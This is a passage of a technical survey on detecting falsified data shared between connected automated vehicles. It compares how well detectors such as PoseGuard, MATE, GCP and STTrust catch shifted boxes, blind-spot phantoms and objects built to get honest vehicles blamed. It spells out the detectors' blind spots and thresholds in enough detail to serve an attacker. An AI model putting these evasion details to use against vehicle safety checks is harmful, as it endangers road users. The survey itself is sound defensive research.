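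CAD caught 47% to 73% of the larger shifts in simulation, less than simple geometry would predict. If a 4-by-2-metre car moves in a random direction, by a distance spread evenly between 0.5 and 2 metres, the falsely covered road exceeds a threshold of 2.7 square metres in about 80% of cases and a threshold of 1.7 in nearly all. Part of the gap probably comes from road that the honest vehicles could not see. Another part comes from attacks that failed to move the box as intended but still count as missed.

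CAD did about as well as chance on shifts under 0.5 metres. In the single-frame tests, its TPR for these shifts was 4.6%, slightly below what random alarms would achieve. On V2X-Real, where noisy maps required a more tolerant threshold, its AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.70 to 0.82 in simulation.

LUCIA and MADE stayed near chance throughout, and ROBOSAC and MATE caught at most 5% of the single-frame shifts. The retest of MADE used only its reconstruction loss and left out its match loss, which compares boxes before and after fusion. The match loss would probably have helped little, because a half-metre sideways shift adds 1 − 0.60, or 0.4, to one box's loss, which raises the average by only 0.02 in a scene with 20 matched boxes.

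In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues report detection rates of 80% for PoseGuard and 11% for the best existing method. These figures match the results of the multi-frame test with AttFusion on OPV2V, one of the settings where the gap was widest. On single frames with the same model, CAD caught about half of the shifts.

### How PoseGuard checks one object at a time

PoseGuard first predicts where each object will go and keeps those whose path comes close to the ego vehicle's planned path, since they could affect its driving. Zhang and colleagues suggest a version that moves each box by about half a metre and checks whether the predicted path would then interfere with the ego vehicle's. This version would keep the taxi even while it was standing still, if a small shift were enough to make it appear to pull out.

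Checking fewer objects also limits false alarms. If each check has an FPR of 5% and the errors are independent, checking 20 objects gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm in a frame, compared with about 10% for two objects.

PoseGuard then compares the fused box for each remaining object with the box that the ego vehicle detects using only its own sensors. If the two overlap enough and their centres are close enough, it accepts the object as genuine. Like the box-based detectors, this filter can miss small shifts. If it accepted any IoU above 0.5 and any centre distance below 1 metre, it would accept an object shifted by half a metre without further checks.

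For each object that fails this comparison, PoseGuard cuts out the part of each vehicle's feature map around the object. It measures how much these patches differ between every pair of vehicles, much as LUCIA does for whole maps, and raises an alarm if the resulting score is above the threshold. PoseGuard takes less than 5 milliseconds per frame on a server with a professional graphics card.

The single-frame tests applied only this last comparison and assumed that the target mattered for driving. In the full detector, an object causes an alarm only if it gets through all three steps, so the earlier steps can only lower the TPR and the FPR. The single-frame rates of 80% to 99% are therefore upper limits for the full detector. If the comparison with the ego vehicle's own box let half of the shifted cars pass as genuine, the full detector could catch at most half of them.

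In the multi-frame tests, PoseGuard's TPR fell to between 58% and 84% in simulation and to about 50% on V2X-Real. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop to grid cell size. A 0.5-metre shift is only slightly more than one 0.4-metre cell, and smaller shifts may leave most features in the same cells. PoseGuard also raised an alarm in all 22 of their closed-loop driving simulations, in which the ego vehicle reacts to the false picture.

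### When the false features have normal strength

PoseGuard's high detection rates depend on a side effect of the attack. In the simulated cases where it did well, the false features around the car were two to three times as strong as a real car's. This extra strength hardly affects an average over 140,800 cells but is obvious in a small patch. On V2X-Real, the false features were only about a fifth stronger than normal, which helps explain PoseGuard's lower TPR there.

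When the false features had normal strength, PoseGuard's single-frame true positive rate (TPR) fell to 9–15%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for the attacker, because strong features make the attack easier to detect and weak ones often fail to move the box.

The paper's own results suggest that the trade-off is mild. At normal strength, the detected box still reached an IoU above 0.5 with the intended position in 42% to 68% of cases on OPV2V, compared with 75% to 94% for the full attack. Some of those cases involved little or no movement, because a car that has not moved already has an IoU above 0.5 with a position half a metre away. A weaker attack that left the average IoU almost unchanged still met the criterion in 9% to 15% of cases. Even allowing for this, many of the attacks that PoseGuard missed had worked.

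On V2X-Real, using normal-strength features weakened the attack even less. At normal strength, 47% of boxes reached an IoU of 0.7 with the intended position, compared with 46% for the full attack.

CAD did better than PoseGuard on these normal-strength cases, with a TPR of 14% to 22% in simulation and 12% on V2X-Real. It measures the box's position on the road, so the strength of the features that produced the box doesn't matter. The two detectors therefore complement each other, but even together they would miss most of these shifts.

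It is also unclear whether PoseGuard compares normalised or raw features. In their description of the method, Zhang and colleagues say it first normalises each patch by dividing its values by their overall length. This would largely remove the difference in strength that made PoseGuard successful. For example, an honest patch with the values (3, 4) has length 5 and becomes (0.6, 0.8). A false patch twice as strong, (6, 8), has length 10 and also becomes (0.6, 0.8). In the results, however, they describe a comparison of raw features, where the same two patches differ by 3 + 4 = 7. The jump in TPR with feature strength fits the raw version better.

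### Ordinary position errors of the same size

Accidental position errors produce the same false strips of conflict. If a collaborator misjudges its own position by half a metre to one side, a 4-metre-long car in its data produces a strip of 2 square metres, the same as a deliberate half-metre shift, so no threshold on area can separate the two.

How often this happens depends on how accurately vehicles locate themselves, and researchers use very different figures for that accuracy. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2023 that vehicles could locate themselves to within 0.1 metres. *Robust Fusion of Object-Level V2X for Learned 3D Object Detection* (2026) tests fusion with noise of up to 2 metres, which it describes as typical of drift in satellite positioning and odometry and of short delays. A half-metre shift should stand out clearly when errors are 0.1 metres, but with errors near 2 metres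 an honest vehicle could place a car in the wrong lane.

Developers of fusion software try to make it tolerate such errors. *Temporal Residual Bottleneck for Robust Asynchronous Collaborative Perception* (2026) reports that raising the position noise on real recordings from 0.1 to 0.5 metres, with a matching rise in heading noise, lowers AP at an IoU of 0.5 only from 0.76 to 0.71. This tolerance is useful on the road, but it also means that a half-metre disagreement between vehicles is normal for the system.

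Buerkle, Geissler and colleagues (2021), in *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach*, work out the trade-off for a single car that checks its detected objects against a grid built from its own LiDAR. The smallest position error that their check is guaranteed to detect is:

smallest error = √2 × (cell size + safety margin) + γ × border uncertainty

The safety margin is extra space around each box that absorbs sensor noise, and γ scales the allowance for uncertainty in the object's outline. With 0.4-metre cells, a margin of 0.1 metres, an uncertainty of 0.1 metres and γ = 1, the smallest error the check is guaranteed to catch is 0.81 metres. Halving the cell size lowers this limit to 0.52 metres. The check will also catch many smaller errors, depending on how the object lies on the grid. Each centimetre of margin added to prevent false alarms raises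 the guaranteed limit by 1.4 centimetres.

Buerkle and colleagues aimed to catch position errors of about 1 metre, which they considered enough to put a car in the wrong lane. That target makes sense for isolated errors but is too loose for a sequence of deliberate ones. In the 2026 tests, shifts of at most 0.5 metres per frame built up to a tracking error of about 1.4 metres. Buerkle and colleagues also argue that errors that make an object seem closer are usually not a safety problem, because the car will drive more cautiously, but this kind of error makes the ego vehicle brake for a stationary taxi.

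Comparing features around one object is also complicated by differences between honest vehicles. Liu and colleagues found that an ordinary change of viewpoint can alter an object's features about as much as a shape built to look different from different sides does. A per-object detector therefore needs a threshold high enough to allow for honest vehicles on opposite sides of a car, so a small false shift can go undetected.

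The pattern of the errors may be more useful than their size for telling them apart from attacks. When a collaborator misjudges its own position, everything it reports shifts in the same direction, whereas a falsified shift affects one car. A detector could estimate the shared offset and subtract it before checking each object. Timing errors mostly move a car along its direction of travel, so a detector could also allow less error sideways than lengthwise, which would make it most sensitive to shifts that imitate a lane change.

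## Places no honest vehicle can see, and evidence gathered over time

All the detectors described so far compare one view with another, so they need an honest vehicle that can see the spot in question. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit for CAD. If no honest vehicle observes the falsified area, no map contradicts the fused picture and CAD raises no alarm. Yet a car gains most from other cars' data about the places it cannot see. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* calls this a "verification asymmetry".

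### A junction with two honest vehicles, then three

An example with invented distances illustrates the limit. The ego vehicle is in the inner lane, and this time the signal pole has no LiDAR. The van in the kerb lane is 6 metres long and starts 10 metres ahead of the ego vehicle's scanner. Its near side is 2.5 metres to the right of the scanner. The crossing begins half a metre past the van and is 3 metres deep. The part of the crossing in the kerb lane covers 10.5 square metres, and the van hides about 7.3 of them from the ego vehicle.

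The second honest vehicle follows 12 metres behind in the same lane. Its line of sight passes the same corner of the van at a flatter angle, so the van hides 7.7 square metres from it, including the whole area hidden from the ego vehicle. More honest cars queued in that lane would not reveal any of that area.

The grey car in the side street can see the crossing, and it reports a pedestrian who is not there. The crossing is hidden from every honest vehicle, so none of their maps label it, and CAD finds no free road under the phantom. The grey car could also mark the crossing as free while a real pedestrian is on it. No honest vehicle's map shows an occupied region there, so the check for missing objects would find nothing either.

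The third honest vehicle, the oncoming car, sees the whole crossing, and its data contradicts the grey car's. The contradiction is small, since a pedestrian covers only about 0.36 square metres. The other two vehicles have no evidence, so there is no majority. To decide between the two cars, the ego vehicle needs another view of the crossing or an earlier reason to trust one sender over the other.

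### How much the blind spots matter

In their 2023 tests, Zhang and colleagues found that honest vehicles' maps covered 95.6% of the area within 30 metres of the victim and 99.9% within 10 metres. Each scenario had three to five connected vehicles, more than many roads will have for years, so coverage on those roads would probably be lower. If the 95.6% refers to a full circle, the uncovered area is about 124 square metres, enough for a dozen cars. The gaps lie behind parked vans and at corners, where drivers also expect hazards.

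False data confined to such gaps usually gets past consensus checks. *Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* tested false data that agrees with the ego vehicle's view where that vehicle sees well and differs where it sees poorly. ROBOSAC accepted 100% of this data on OPV2V, 96.1% on the simulated dataset V2XSet and 98.5% on V2V4Real, a set of real recordings. FLD, which compares features, accepted 100%, 92.5% and 85.7% on the same datasets. With the same perception model, both checks rejected all three of the tested attacks that ignored what the ego vehicle could see. On OPV2V, the false data lowered AP at an IoU of 0.5 from 0.91 to 0.53, and ROBOSAC recovered none of the loss.

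These rates depend on how much the sender knows about the other vehicles' views. FLD accepted 97.6% of the false data in a variant built without access to the victim's perception model. It accepted 37.3% when the sender had only its own sensor data and the vehicles' positions. The features that vehicles share therefore also reveal where each vehicle cannot see, as CAD's maps do.

Zhang and colleagues argued in 2026 that attacks in blind spots do little harm on the road. Nearby objects usually cause the blind spots, which therefore tend to be farther off, often several lanes away. In their example scene, the closest error is more than 20 metres from the victim. In their view, an attacker can either falsify nearby objects and risk detection or falsify distant ones to little effect.

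This is plausible for many blind spots, but the evidence for it is one representative scene, not data on how far away such errors usually are. The opposing evidence is also incomplete, because AP does not measure how many of the false objects were in the ego vehicle's path. The junction is a counterexample to the general claim. If a pedestrian stands 1 metre past the van and 1 metre closer to the kerb than its near side, the ego vehicle's scanner can see them only from 3.5 metres away. At 50 km/h, the car draws level with them a quarter of a second later.

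### What movement can reveal

Real objects persist from one frame to the next and move in limited ways. A box that jumps 5 metres in 100 milliseconds would have to be travelling at 180 km/h. A car that suddenly appears in the middle of an open road, or vanishes from it, is equally suspicious. The ego vehicle can check a sender's data for such events without seeing the place itself, so changes over time are the main source of evidence about blind spots.

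Real objects also appear suddenly. A cyclist who rides out from behind a lorry is new to every vehicle on the other side. Whether the appearance is suspicious depends on what the sender could see a moment earlier, so a detector has to estimate each sender's field of view as well as track the objects that sender reports.

The ego vehicle can also build a record of each sender over time. A car that has correctly reported twenty checkable objects seems more reliable about an uncheckable one, but only if it behaves the same way in both kinds of place. In the attacks above, the sender gives false reports only where the ego vehicle can't check them.

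### MATE: trust in senders and in objects

*Security-Aware Sensor Fusion with MATE* (Hallyburton and Pajic, ACM CCS 2025) describes a method that keeps separate trust estimates for senders and for the objects being tracked. The method estimates which tracked objects lie in each sender's field of view and compares that list with what the sender reported. If a sender should see an object, reporting it counts as evidence for the object, and failing to report it counts as evidence against the object. A sender with no view of the place doesn't affect the estimate for an object there.

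MATE converts each comparison into a "pseudomeasurement", a piece of evidence about trust. It represents each trust value by a Beta distribution, which describes an uncertain proportion with two running totals, a for supporting evidence and b for contrary evidence. In simplified form, a piece of evidence with value v (1 for agreement, 0 for disagreement) and weight c changes them as follows:

a ← a + c × v

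b ← b + c × (1 − v)

average trust = a / (a + b)

The totals also record how much evidence there is. A sender with a = b = 1 and one with a = b = 50 both have an average trust of 0.5, but the second value is much more certain.

Suppose a sender starts at a = b = 1 and agrees with the others once per frame for 20 frames. Its trust rises to 21/22, or 0.95. If it then lies in every frame, its trust first drops below 0.5 in the 21st frame of lying, about two seconds after it started. MATE shortens this delay with a negativity bias, which gives contrary evidence more weight. If disagreement counted three times as much as agreement, trust would fall below 0.5 after seven frames. The same bias also makes an honest sender lose more trust for occasional mistakes.

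A long honest record therefore delays the alarm, and so does reporting real objects accurately alongside a false one. A sender that reports ten real cars and one phantom per frame settles at a trust of about 0.91, or 0.77 if disagreements get triple weight. MATE therefore also needs trust values for individual objects.

Suppose the grey car and the oncoming car at the junction both have a trust of 0.95, and each piece of evidence is weighted by its sender's trust. If only the oncoming car contradicts the phantom pedestrian, a and b grow equally and the phantom's trust stays at 0.5. A second honest witness would lower it to 0.34 after ten frames. Without any witness, only a grows. If the grey car's own reports count as evidence for its pedestrian, the phantom's trust then reaches 0.91 after ten frames of repeated reports.

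Hallyburton and Pajic list low vehicle density and coordinated senders among the method's limits. The field-of-view estimate is another weak point, because a sender that falsifies its field of view may escape the penalty for omitting an object. In their case studies, each attack starts two seconds into the run, so the detector has already received honest data.

MATE performed worse in other groups' tests, described earlier, where it missed nearly all small shifts and sometimes rated an honest vehicle as untrustworthy when there was no attack.

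### GCP: following doubtful objects back through five frames

*GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines a check on the current frame with a check on movement. For the first, it compares the boxes that the ego vehicle detects alone with those it detects together with one collaborator, much as MADE does. It then multiplies each mismatch by the ego vehicle's confidence at that location, so a mismatch of 1.0 counts as 0.9 where confidence is 0.9, but only 0.1 where it is 0.1.

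This weighting stops the detector from punishing honest collaborators for reporting things the ego vehicle cannot see. It also nearly switches the check off in blind spots, so GCP has to judge those places by movement:

1. It selects the doubtful boxes, meaning those that the ego vehicle detects with low confidence and those that appear only with the collaborator's help.
2. It looks for the best match to each box in the previous frame, then for the best match to that one in the frame before, and so on through five frames.
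3. It passes each complete chain of six boxes to an autoencoder trained on ordinary motion. The box corners give eight numbers per frame, or 48 per chain, and a large reconstruction error means unusual movement.
4. It adds a fixed penalty for every box whose chain breaks.
5. It combines this total with the current-frame score, converts the result into a p-value using clean data and applies the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, as MADE does.

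Tao and colleagues tested it on the simulated V2X-Sim data with two attackers and a quarter of all messages falsified. The false data was concentrated where the victim was unsure:

| Defence | AP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|
| None | 54.8 |
| MADE | 64.0 |
| Ignoring all collaborators | 64.1 |
| CP-Guard | 67.2 |
| ROBOSAC | 68.1 |
| GCP, current frame only | 69.2 |
| GCP, movement only | 66.0 |
| GCP, both | 76.6 |
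| No attack | 80.5 |

Each half of GCP alone does little better than ignoring every collaborator, but together they recover 85% of the lost average precision (AP). When the two attackers coordinated, AP fell only to 74.3. With three attackers and half of all messages falsified, AP was about 70.

The results are less informative about false alarms. Tao and colleagues set the target for the false discovery rate at 36%, compared with 5% for MADE. With only honest collaborators, this target permits at least one false flag in up to 36% of frames. At that setting, GCP caught every attack in a sample of 389 messages from a single scene. With no attackers present, it lowered AP from 80.5 to 78.4, a loss of an eighth of what cooperation had added. That modest loss suggests either that the actual rate was well below the limit or that data from other vehicles usually made up for the rejected vehicle's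 data.

GCP adds about 26 milliseconds of computing per frame on a server graphics card, and Tao and colleagues describe its detection delay as zero frames. The zero-frame delay applies to senders that the ego vehicle has followed for at least five frames. For a new sender, GCP relies on the current-frame check until it has five frames of history, which takes half a second at ten frames a second.

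GCP's handling of rejected messages could reopen this gap. It fills in a missing frame by extrapolating, but after more than three missing frames in a row it clears the history and starts again. A sender flagged for four consecutive frames would then face only the weaker check for a while. Tao and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

### STTrust: a probation period and a running record

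STTrust is stricter with newcomers. It makes three checks on every message. The first compares the collaborator's feature map with the ego vehicle's and rejects the message if the two have little in common. The thresholds are loose. For example, the areas where each map shows objects need an IoU of only 0.1.

STTrust's second check compares a sender's current message with its previous one. It marks the cells where each message's features indicate an object, corrects for the movement of the ego vehicle and the objects, and computes the IoU between the two sets of cells. An IoU of at least 0.45 is graded "good", 0.30 or less is "hard" evidence of an anomaly, and anything between is "soft". A message that fails the first check also counts as hard evidence.

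The third check is a trust score between 0 and 1. A new sender starts at 0 and gains 0.2 for each consecutive good frame, so it needs five in a row. After that, the score changes as follows:

- good: trust ← trust + (1 − trust) / R, where R sets the speed of recovery
- soft: trust ← trust − 0.1
- hard: trust ← trust − 0.5

STTrust also adds up anomalies over the last 11 graded frames, counting 1 for a soft anomaly and 2 for a hard one. A total of 2 suspends the sender until it has four good frames in a row and a trust of at least 0.8. A total of 20, such as ten hard frames out of 11, excludes the sender permanently. The ego vehicle uses a message only if it passes the first check, its grade is good and its sender is in good standing.

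An established sender therefore loses its influence in the first frame that looks wrong. The delay affects newcomers and honest senders that are regaining influence. One difficult frame excludes an honest sender for at least that frame and the next three.

The paper's tests on OPV2V separate the contributions of the three checks. TPR here is the share of attackers' messages that STTrust rejected, and FPR is the share of honest messages that it rejected. The ranges cover three versions of the blind-spot attack:

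| Checks in use | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Current frame | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| Current frame and movement, one threshold | 81–92% | 29% |
| Current frame and movement, two thresholds | 39–80% | 4–6% |
| All three | 95–100% | 30% |

STTrust detects over 90% of such attacks, but it also rejects three in ten honest messages. These rejections had little effect on AP, which at an IoU of 0.7 was 0.77 with STTrust and 0.80 with perfect exclusion of the attackers. This is probably because another vehicle often saw the same objects. On an emptier road, the rejected message could be the only one covering the area behind the van.

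Part of the 30% must come from the probation period. The rest is probably concentrated in particular senders or scenes rather than spread randomly across frames. If an honest sender had an independent 70% chance of a good grade in each frame, it would need 16 or 17 frames on average to get five in a row. It would also keep being suspended again, so its acceptance rate would be far below 70%.

STTrust also did well against senders that falsified only some of their messages. When an attacker falsified one message in every five, STTrust rejected all of its messages because the attacker never had time to regain trust. It is doubtful that this helped, since AP at an IoU of 0.7 was 0.79 without a defence and 0.78 with STTrust.

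### New senders, lost messages and position noise

GCP accepts a new sender's data after a single-frame check, which blind-spot attacks pass. STTrust ignores a new sender for about half a second. Two cars approaching each other, each travelling at 50 km/h, get 14 metres closer in that time. That delay matters little if they come into radio contact 200 metres apart, but much more if they meet at a blind corner.

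Both approaches depend on recognising the same sender from one frame to the next, so a sender that changes its certificate under the European privacy rules loses any good record and escapes any permanent exclusion.

Each lost message also prevents STTrust from grading the next one, so at a loss rate of q, it can grade only (1 − q)² of messages. In these tests, it accepted 72.6% of honest messages with a perfect connection. Multiplying this by (1 − q)² predicts acceptance rates of 59%, 46% and 36% at loss rates of 10%, 20% and 30%, close to the measured 58%, 45% and 34%. A constant delay of one or two frames made almost no difference.

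Position noise is much more damaging. With a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, STTrust accepted only 4.4% of honest messages, and with 0.5 metres it accepted none. A heading error of half a degree lowered the rate to 0.1%. STTrust still rejected every attack, but that means little when it also rejected nearly all honest messages.

*Zero-Query Transferable Pretend Benign Attacks with Amortized Online Generation for Cooperative Perception* defends STTrust's rejection of noisy honest data by arguing that the data added almost nothing to perception. That was true of the perception model tested, whose AP at an IoU of 0.7 was no higher with the honest data than with STTrust. But fusion software built to tolerate noise can still benefit from such data, which STTrust would discard. Errors of 0.2 metres are also within the range that many researchers expect on ordinary roads.

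The tests on real recordings don't show how STTrust would perform there. On V2V4Real, it matched the average precision (AP) achieved by perfectly excluding the attacker, against all three versions of the attack. But the dataset has only two vehicles per scene, so the ego vehicle's only collaborator is the attacker, and a detector that rejected every message would get the same score. GCP's results come only from simulation.

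### False objects that move like real ones

Temporal checks look for implausible movement, so they miss a false object that moves plausibly. In GCP, a phantom that first appears in a blind spot has no history, and its broken chain adds a penalty. A real pedestrian who has just stepped into the sender's view also has a broken chain, which also adds a penalty. If the phantom persists for six frames and moves smoothly, its chain is complete and looks like any other complete chain.

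Tao and colleagues list slow drift as an open limitation of GCP and note that their attacks were not designed to produce consistent movement over time. Zhang and colleagues studied this kind of attack in 2026, shifting objects in steps small enough for the ego vehicle's tracking software to accept as real movement. Their comparison of detectors included MATE but not GCP or STTrust.

STTrust still rejected at least 98.5% of the attacker's messages in a test with one smoother attack, in which the falsified features changed less between frames. According to the paper, this result may not extend to every attack designed for consistency. Keeping features similar from frame to frame also differs from making a false car follow a believable path.

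STTrust is also weak against a single false object, whatever its path, because its movement check compares all the cells in a sender's map at once. Suppose a sender reports ten cars of equal size whose cells match perfectly from frame to frame. If a phantom car of the same size suddenly appears, the IoU is 10/11, or 0.91, about twice what a good grade requires. The sender would have to add 13 such phantoms in one frame to lose the grade. The attacks in the tests altered many places at once, which probably explains why the check caught them.

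The sender of a false object in a blind spot cannot stop the ego vehicle from eventually driving on and seeing the place for itself. If the ego vehicle kept a list of earlier claims, it could then check them and lower its trust in any sender whose pedestrian was never there. At the junction, that evidence arrives 3.5 metres before the crossing, too late to affect whether the ego vehicle brakes. It can only help in the next encounter, provided that the sender still has the same identity.

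## False alarms that fall on honest vehicles

Lowering trust in a sender helps only if the detector has picked the right one. When two vehicles' views contradict each other, the ego vehicle has to work out whether something is wrong and, separately, which vehicle is wrong. CAD mainly does the first, by marking a place on the road. MATE, MADE, LUCIA and ROBOSAC score or reject senders, so they can correctly detect a contradiction and still penalise an honest vehicle.

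Two conflicting reports alone do not show which vehicle is at fault. If more vehicles report, the system can take a vote, but the vote can go against the vehicle that is right.

Suppose three honest vehicles can all see a parked car, and each one's detector independently misses it in 10% of frames. All three detect it in 73% of frames, exactly one misses it in 24%, and exactly two miss it in 2.7%. These honest vehicles contradict each other in 27% of frames. A majority vote usually flags the vehicle that missed the car, but in one contradiction out of ten it flags the only vehicle that detected it. With ten such cars in view, 96% of frames contain at least one contradiction.

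### Why honest vehicles disagree

A miss rate of 10% is realistic for an honest vehicle. In their trust-poisoning study, Liu and colleagues placed an ordinary car within 40 metres of an honest vehicle and in its view, then counted the frames in which none of the vehicle's own detected boxes touched the car. In the simulated OPV2V scenes, the vehicle missed the car in 9% of frames with the perception model PointPillars and 20% with another model, PIXOR. On the real V2X-Real recordings, it missed the car in 33% of frames with PointPillars.

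One honest vehicle can detect a car clearly while another is unsure of it, because they see it from different distances and angles. If a LiDAR's lasers are 0.4 degrees apart, about 11 of them hit a car 1.5 metres tall at 20 metres, but only about 4 do at 50 metres. From directly behind, the LiDAR hits a surface less than 2 metres wide, while from the side it gets an outline more than 4 metres long.

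Occlusion can cause false alarms when the detector misjudges what a vehicle could see. According to Hallyburton and Pajic, older trust schemes gave every sensor a fixed field of view, such as a circle, so they could penalise a car for not reporting something behind a bus. MATE traces the LiDAR's rays and treats each direction as visible out to its farthest return. This is much better but can still fail. If a few laser beams pass over the bonnet of a parked car and hit a wall, MATE counts the whole line to the wall as visible, including a spot where the parked car hides a child. It would then lower the vehicle's trust for not reporting the child.

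Liu and colleagues measured honest vehicles' errors on OPV2V for the SABER paper. Most of the wrong boxes were more than 50 metres from the observing vehicle, and most errors were brief. SABER therefore examines an object most closely only when it is near at least one vehicle and a contradiction about it persists.

### Penalties in scenes without an attack

The trust-poisoning study includes a control condition with an ordinary car and no attack. Liu and colleagues picked one honest vehicle at random in each scene and counted how often the detector penalised it. The detectors make different kinds of decision, so each needed its own criterion:

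- **MATE:** the vehicle's trust is below a threshold at the end of a ten-frame run. This happened in 13% to 28% of runs.
- **LUCIA:** the vehicle's trust score in a frame is below 0.1, which leaves it with less than a tenth of the influence on the fused picture. This happened in 30% to 37% of frames.
- **MADE:** another honest vehicle marks it as malicious in a frame. This happened in 9% to 10% of frames.

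The three rates cannot be ranked against each other. The ranges cover different perception models and datasets, and MATE's rate covers a full second of driving, while MADE's covers a tenth of a second. If MADE's errors were independent between frames, a 10% false alarm rate per frame would lead to at least one wrongful exclusion in 65% of ten-frame runs.

MADE's rate is also twice its 5% target. Part of the excess may come from how false alarms were counted. If a mark from any one of several honest vehicles counted as a false alarm, two observers with independent 5% error rates would produce a rate of 9.75%.

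LUCIA does not label any vehicle an attacker, and a low score could mean only that other vehicles had better views. The AP figures suggest, though, that its low scores substantially reduce detection accuracy. With the fusion model AttFusion and no attack, AP on OPV2V was 88.6 with normal fusion, 87.4 with MADE and 80.8 with LUCIA. Removing the honest vehicle from every frame gave 78.0, so LUCIA lowered AP by nearly three-quarters as much as removing that vehicle did.

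MATE performed similarly in the later SABER tests. Just before the attacks began, 22% to 28% of the vehicles were below its threshold, while ROBOSAC rejected 0% to 3% and SABER flagged 0% to 1.5%. MATE's threshold was 0.8 in those tests and 0.4 in the main trust-poisoning tests, where Liu and colleagues adjusted it to the number of tracked objects. An honest vehicle's normal score evidently depends on the setting, so a threshold that works on one road may flag too many honest vehicles on another.

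### An object that looks different from different sides

An attacker can also provoke these errors. In Liu and colleagues' TrustFlip attack, a physical object on the road is detectable from most directions but hard to detect from one. The honest vehicle on that side reports no object, the others report one, and the detector finds a single vehicle that keeps disagreeing with the rest. The attacker needs no radio, and signatures offer no protection because every vehicle honestly reports what it detects.

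Liu and colleagues tested three designs. For each detector, the table compares the control condition with the design that caused the most penalties. Where2comm is a fusion model that shares only the more informative parts of a feature map.

| Detector | Perception model and data | Ordinary car | Deceptive object |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATE | PointPillars, OPV2V | 12.9% | 87.8% |
| MATE | PIXOR, OPV2V | 19.7% | 42.9% |
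| MATE | PointPillars, V2X-Real | 27.8% | 55.2% |
| MADE | AttFusion, OPV2V | 9.9% | 52.1% |
| MADE | Where2comm, OPV2V | 9.9% | 46.0% |
| MADE | AttFusion, V2X-Real | 9.3% | 44.4% |
| LUCIA | AttFusion, OPV2V | 31.7% | 39.1% |
| LUCIA | Where2comm, OPV2V | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| LUCIA | AttFusion, V2X-Real | 29.6% | 40.3% |
| LUCIA | Where2comm, V2X-Real | 30.2% | 39.8% |

The 88% is the worst case, and 13% of those runs would have ended in a penalty anyway. The attacker in these tests knew the perception model and the detector in advance, so the rates are closer to an upper limit than to what a casual attempt would achieve. Real LiDAR scans of physical prototypes confirmed that the objects look different from different sides, but the penalty rates come from simulated scenes and from objects added to recordings.

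CAD reported a conflict at the object's location in 48% to 51% of frames. These alarms are arguably correct, because the vehicles' maps do contradict each other there, but the system makes a mistake if it then drops the honest vehicle's data.

### Sensitivity and correct blame

Liu and colleagues call the underlying problem a sensitivity-attribution dilemma. A detector that reacts strongly to one disputed object can catch a sender who falsifies a single object, but an attacker can also exploit that sensitivity to make it flag an honest vehicle. A detector that smooths over such disputes is harder to exploit this way, but it also misses the dishonest sender.

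ROBOSAC is among the methods least sensitive to deceptive objects. Liu and colleagues varied the agreement it required from 0.3 to 0.8, and the objects had little effect at any setting. One disputed box barely changes the agreement between whole lists of boxes, which is also why ROBOSAC missed single falsified objects in the SABER tests.

Raising ROBOSAC's threshold further would penalise honest vehicles for revealing objects the ego vehicle cannot see. If the ego vehicle sees 15 cars and an honest collaborator reveals 5 more behind a lorry, agreement falls to 15/20, or 0.75, which is below a threshold of 0.8.

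For MATE, the balance depends on its negativity bias, the extra weight it gives to disagreement. With triple weight, the sender in the earlier example that reports ten real cars and one phantom settles at a trust of 0.77. An honest vehicle that disagrees in one comparison out of ten settles at 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75, so the attacker is slightly more trusted.

Making the penalty heavier does not separate them. Liu and colleagues tried this in late fusion with one falsified object per attacker, keeping MATE's threshold fixed:

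| Detector | Missing object: TPR | Missing object: FPR | Phantom object: TPR | Phantom object: FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATE, standard penalty | 97.2% | 14.5% | 11.4% | 10.1% |
| MATE, doubled | 99.8% | 22.6% | 23.1% | 18.9% |
| MATE, quadrupled | 99.8% | 31.0% | 35.6% | 32.0% |
| SABER | 90.3% | 3.5% | 100% | 5.6% |

For phantom objects, MATE flagged attackers and honest vehicles at nearly the same rate, whatever the penalty. For missing objects, it flagged almost every attacker, and the additional vehicles flagged under heavier penalties were mostly honest.

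SABER catches single-object falsification with few false flags, so it seems to escape the dilemma, but it relies on honest errors being brief and far away. The deceptive object can stay close by and keep producing the same contradiction. Because SABER assesses each object separately, correct reports about other cars could not offset this contradiction. SABER would probably be among the easier detectors to mislead, though Liu and colleagues did not test it against such objects.

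Sensitivity also depends on the kind of error. MATE reacted most strongly to the deceptive objects but missed nearly all the small shifts in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. A detector can therefore both miss a dishonest sender and blame an honest one. A detector's false alarms can also vary with the fusion model. On OPV2V, LUCIA penalised the honest vehicle more often with Where2comm than with AttFusion, probably because Where2comm leaves out most of the empty road, so one disputed object makes up a larger part of what LUCIA compares.

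### The cost of losing an honest vehicle

To find out how much a wrongful exclusion could cost, Liu and colleagues removed the designated honest vehicle from every frame of ordinary OPV2V scenes:

| Perception model | AP with the vehicle | AP without it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIXOR, late fusion | 66.6 | 61.7 | 4.8 |
| PointPillars, late fusion | 85.8 | 75.4 | 10.4 |
| AttFusion | 88.6 | 78.0 | 10.6 |
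| Where2comm | 84.7 | 75.2 | 9.5 |

MADE drops a vehicle only in the frames where it flags that vehicle, so the loss it causes should be roughly this one multiplied by the flag rate. With AttFusion and no attack, that gives 9.9% of 10.6, or 1.0 points, close to the measured 1.2. With the worst deceptive object, it gives 5.5 points, while the measured loss compared with normal fusion was 7.0. Some of the difference probably comes from the object, which is harder to detect than a normal car.

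MATE's false alarms do less harm because it lowers a vehicle's weight instead of removing it. When MATE penalised the honest vehicle in 88% of runs, AP fell from 87.1 to 83.0, still above the 75.4 without that vehicle.

The study's headline loss of up to 6.0 points matches the result for LUCIA with AttFusion, where AP fell from 80.8 to 74.8. Counted penalties probably caused little of that loss, because the share of frames with a penalty rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%. Most of it probably came from the way the object disturbed fusion, or from weight cuts that stayed above the 0.1 limit and so were not counted.

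Averages over randomly chosen vehicles also understate the worst cases. The most valuable collaborator is the vehicle that sees what no other vehicle can, but an unusual viewpoint is also a common reason for looking like an outlier. In 50 scenes chosen partly because the honest vehicle saw much that others could not, the loss in AP reached 13 points.

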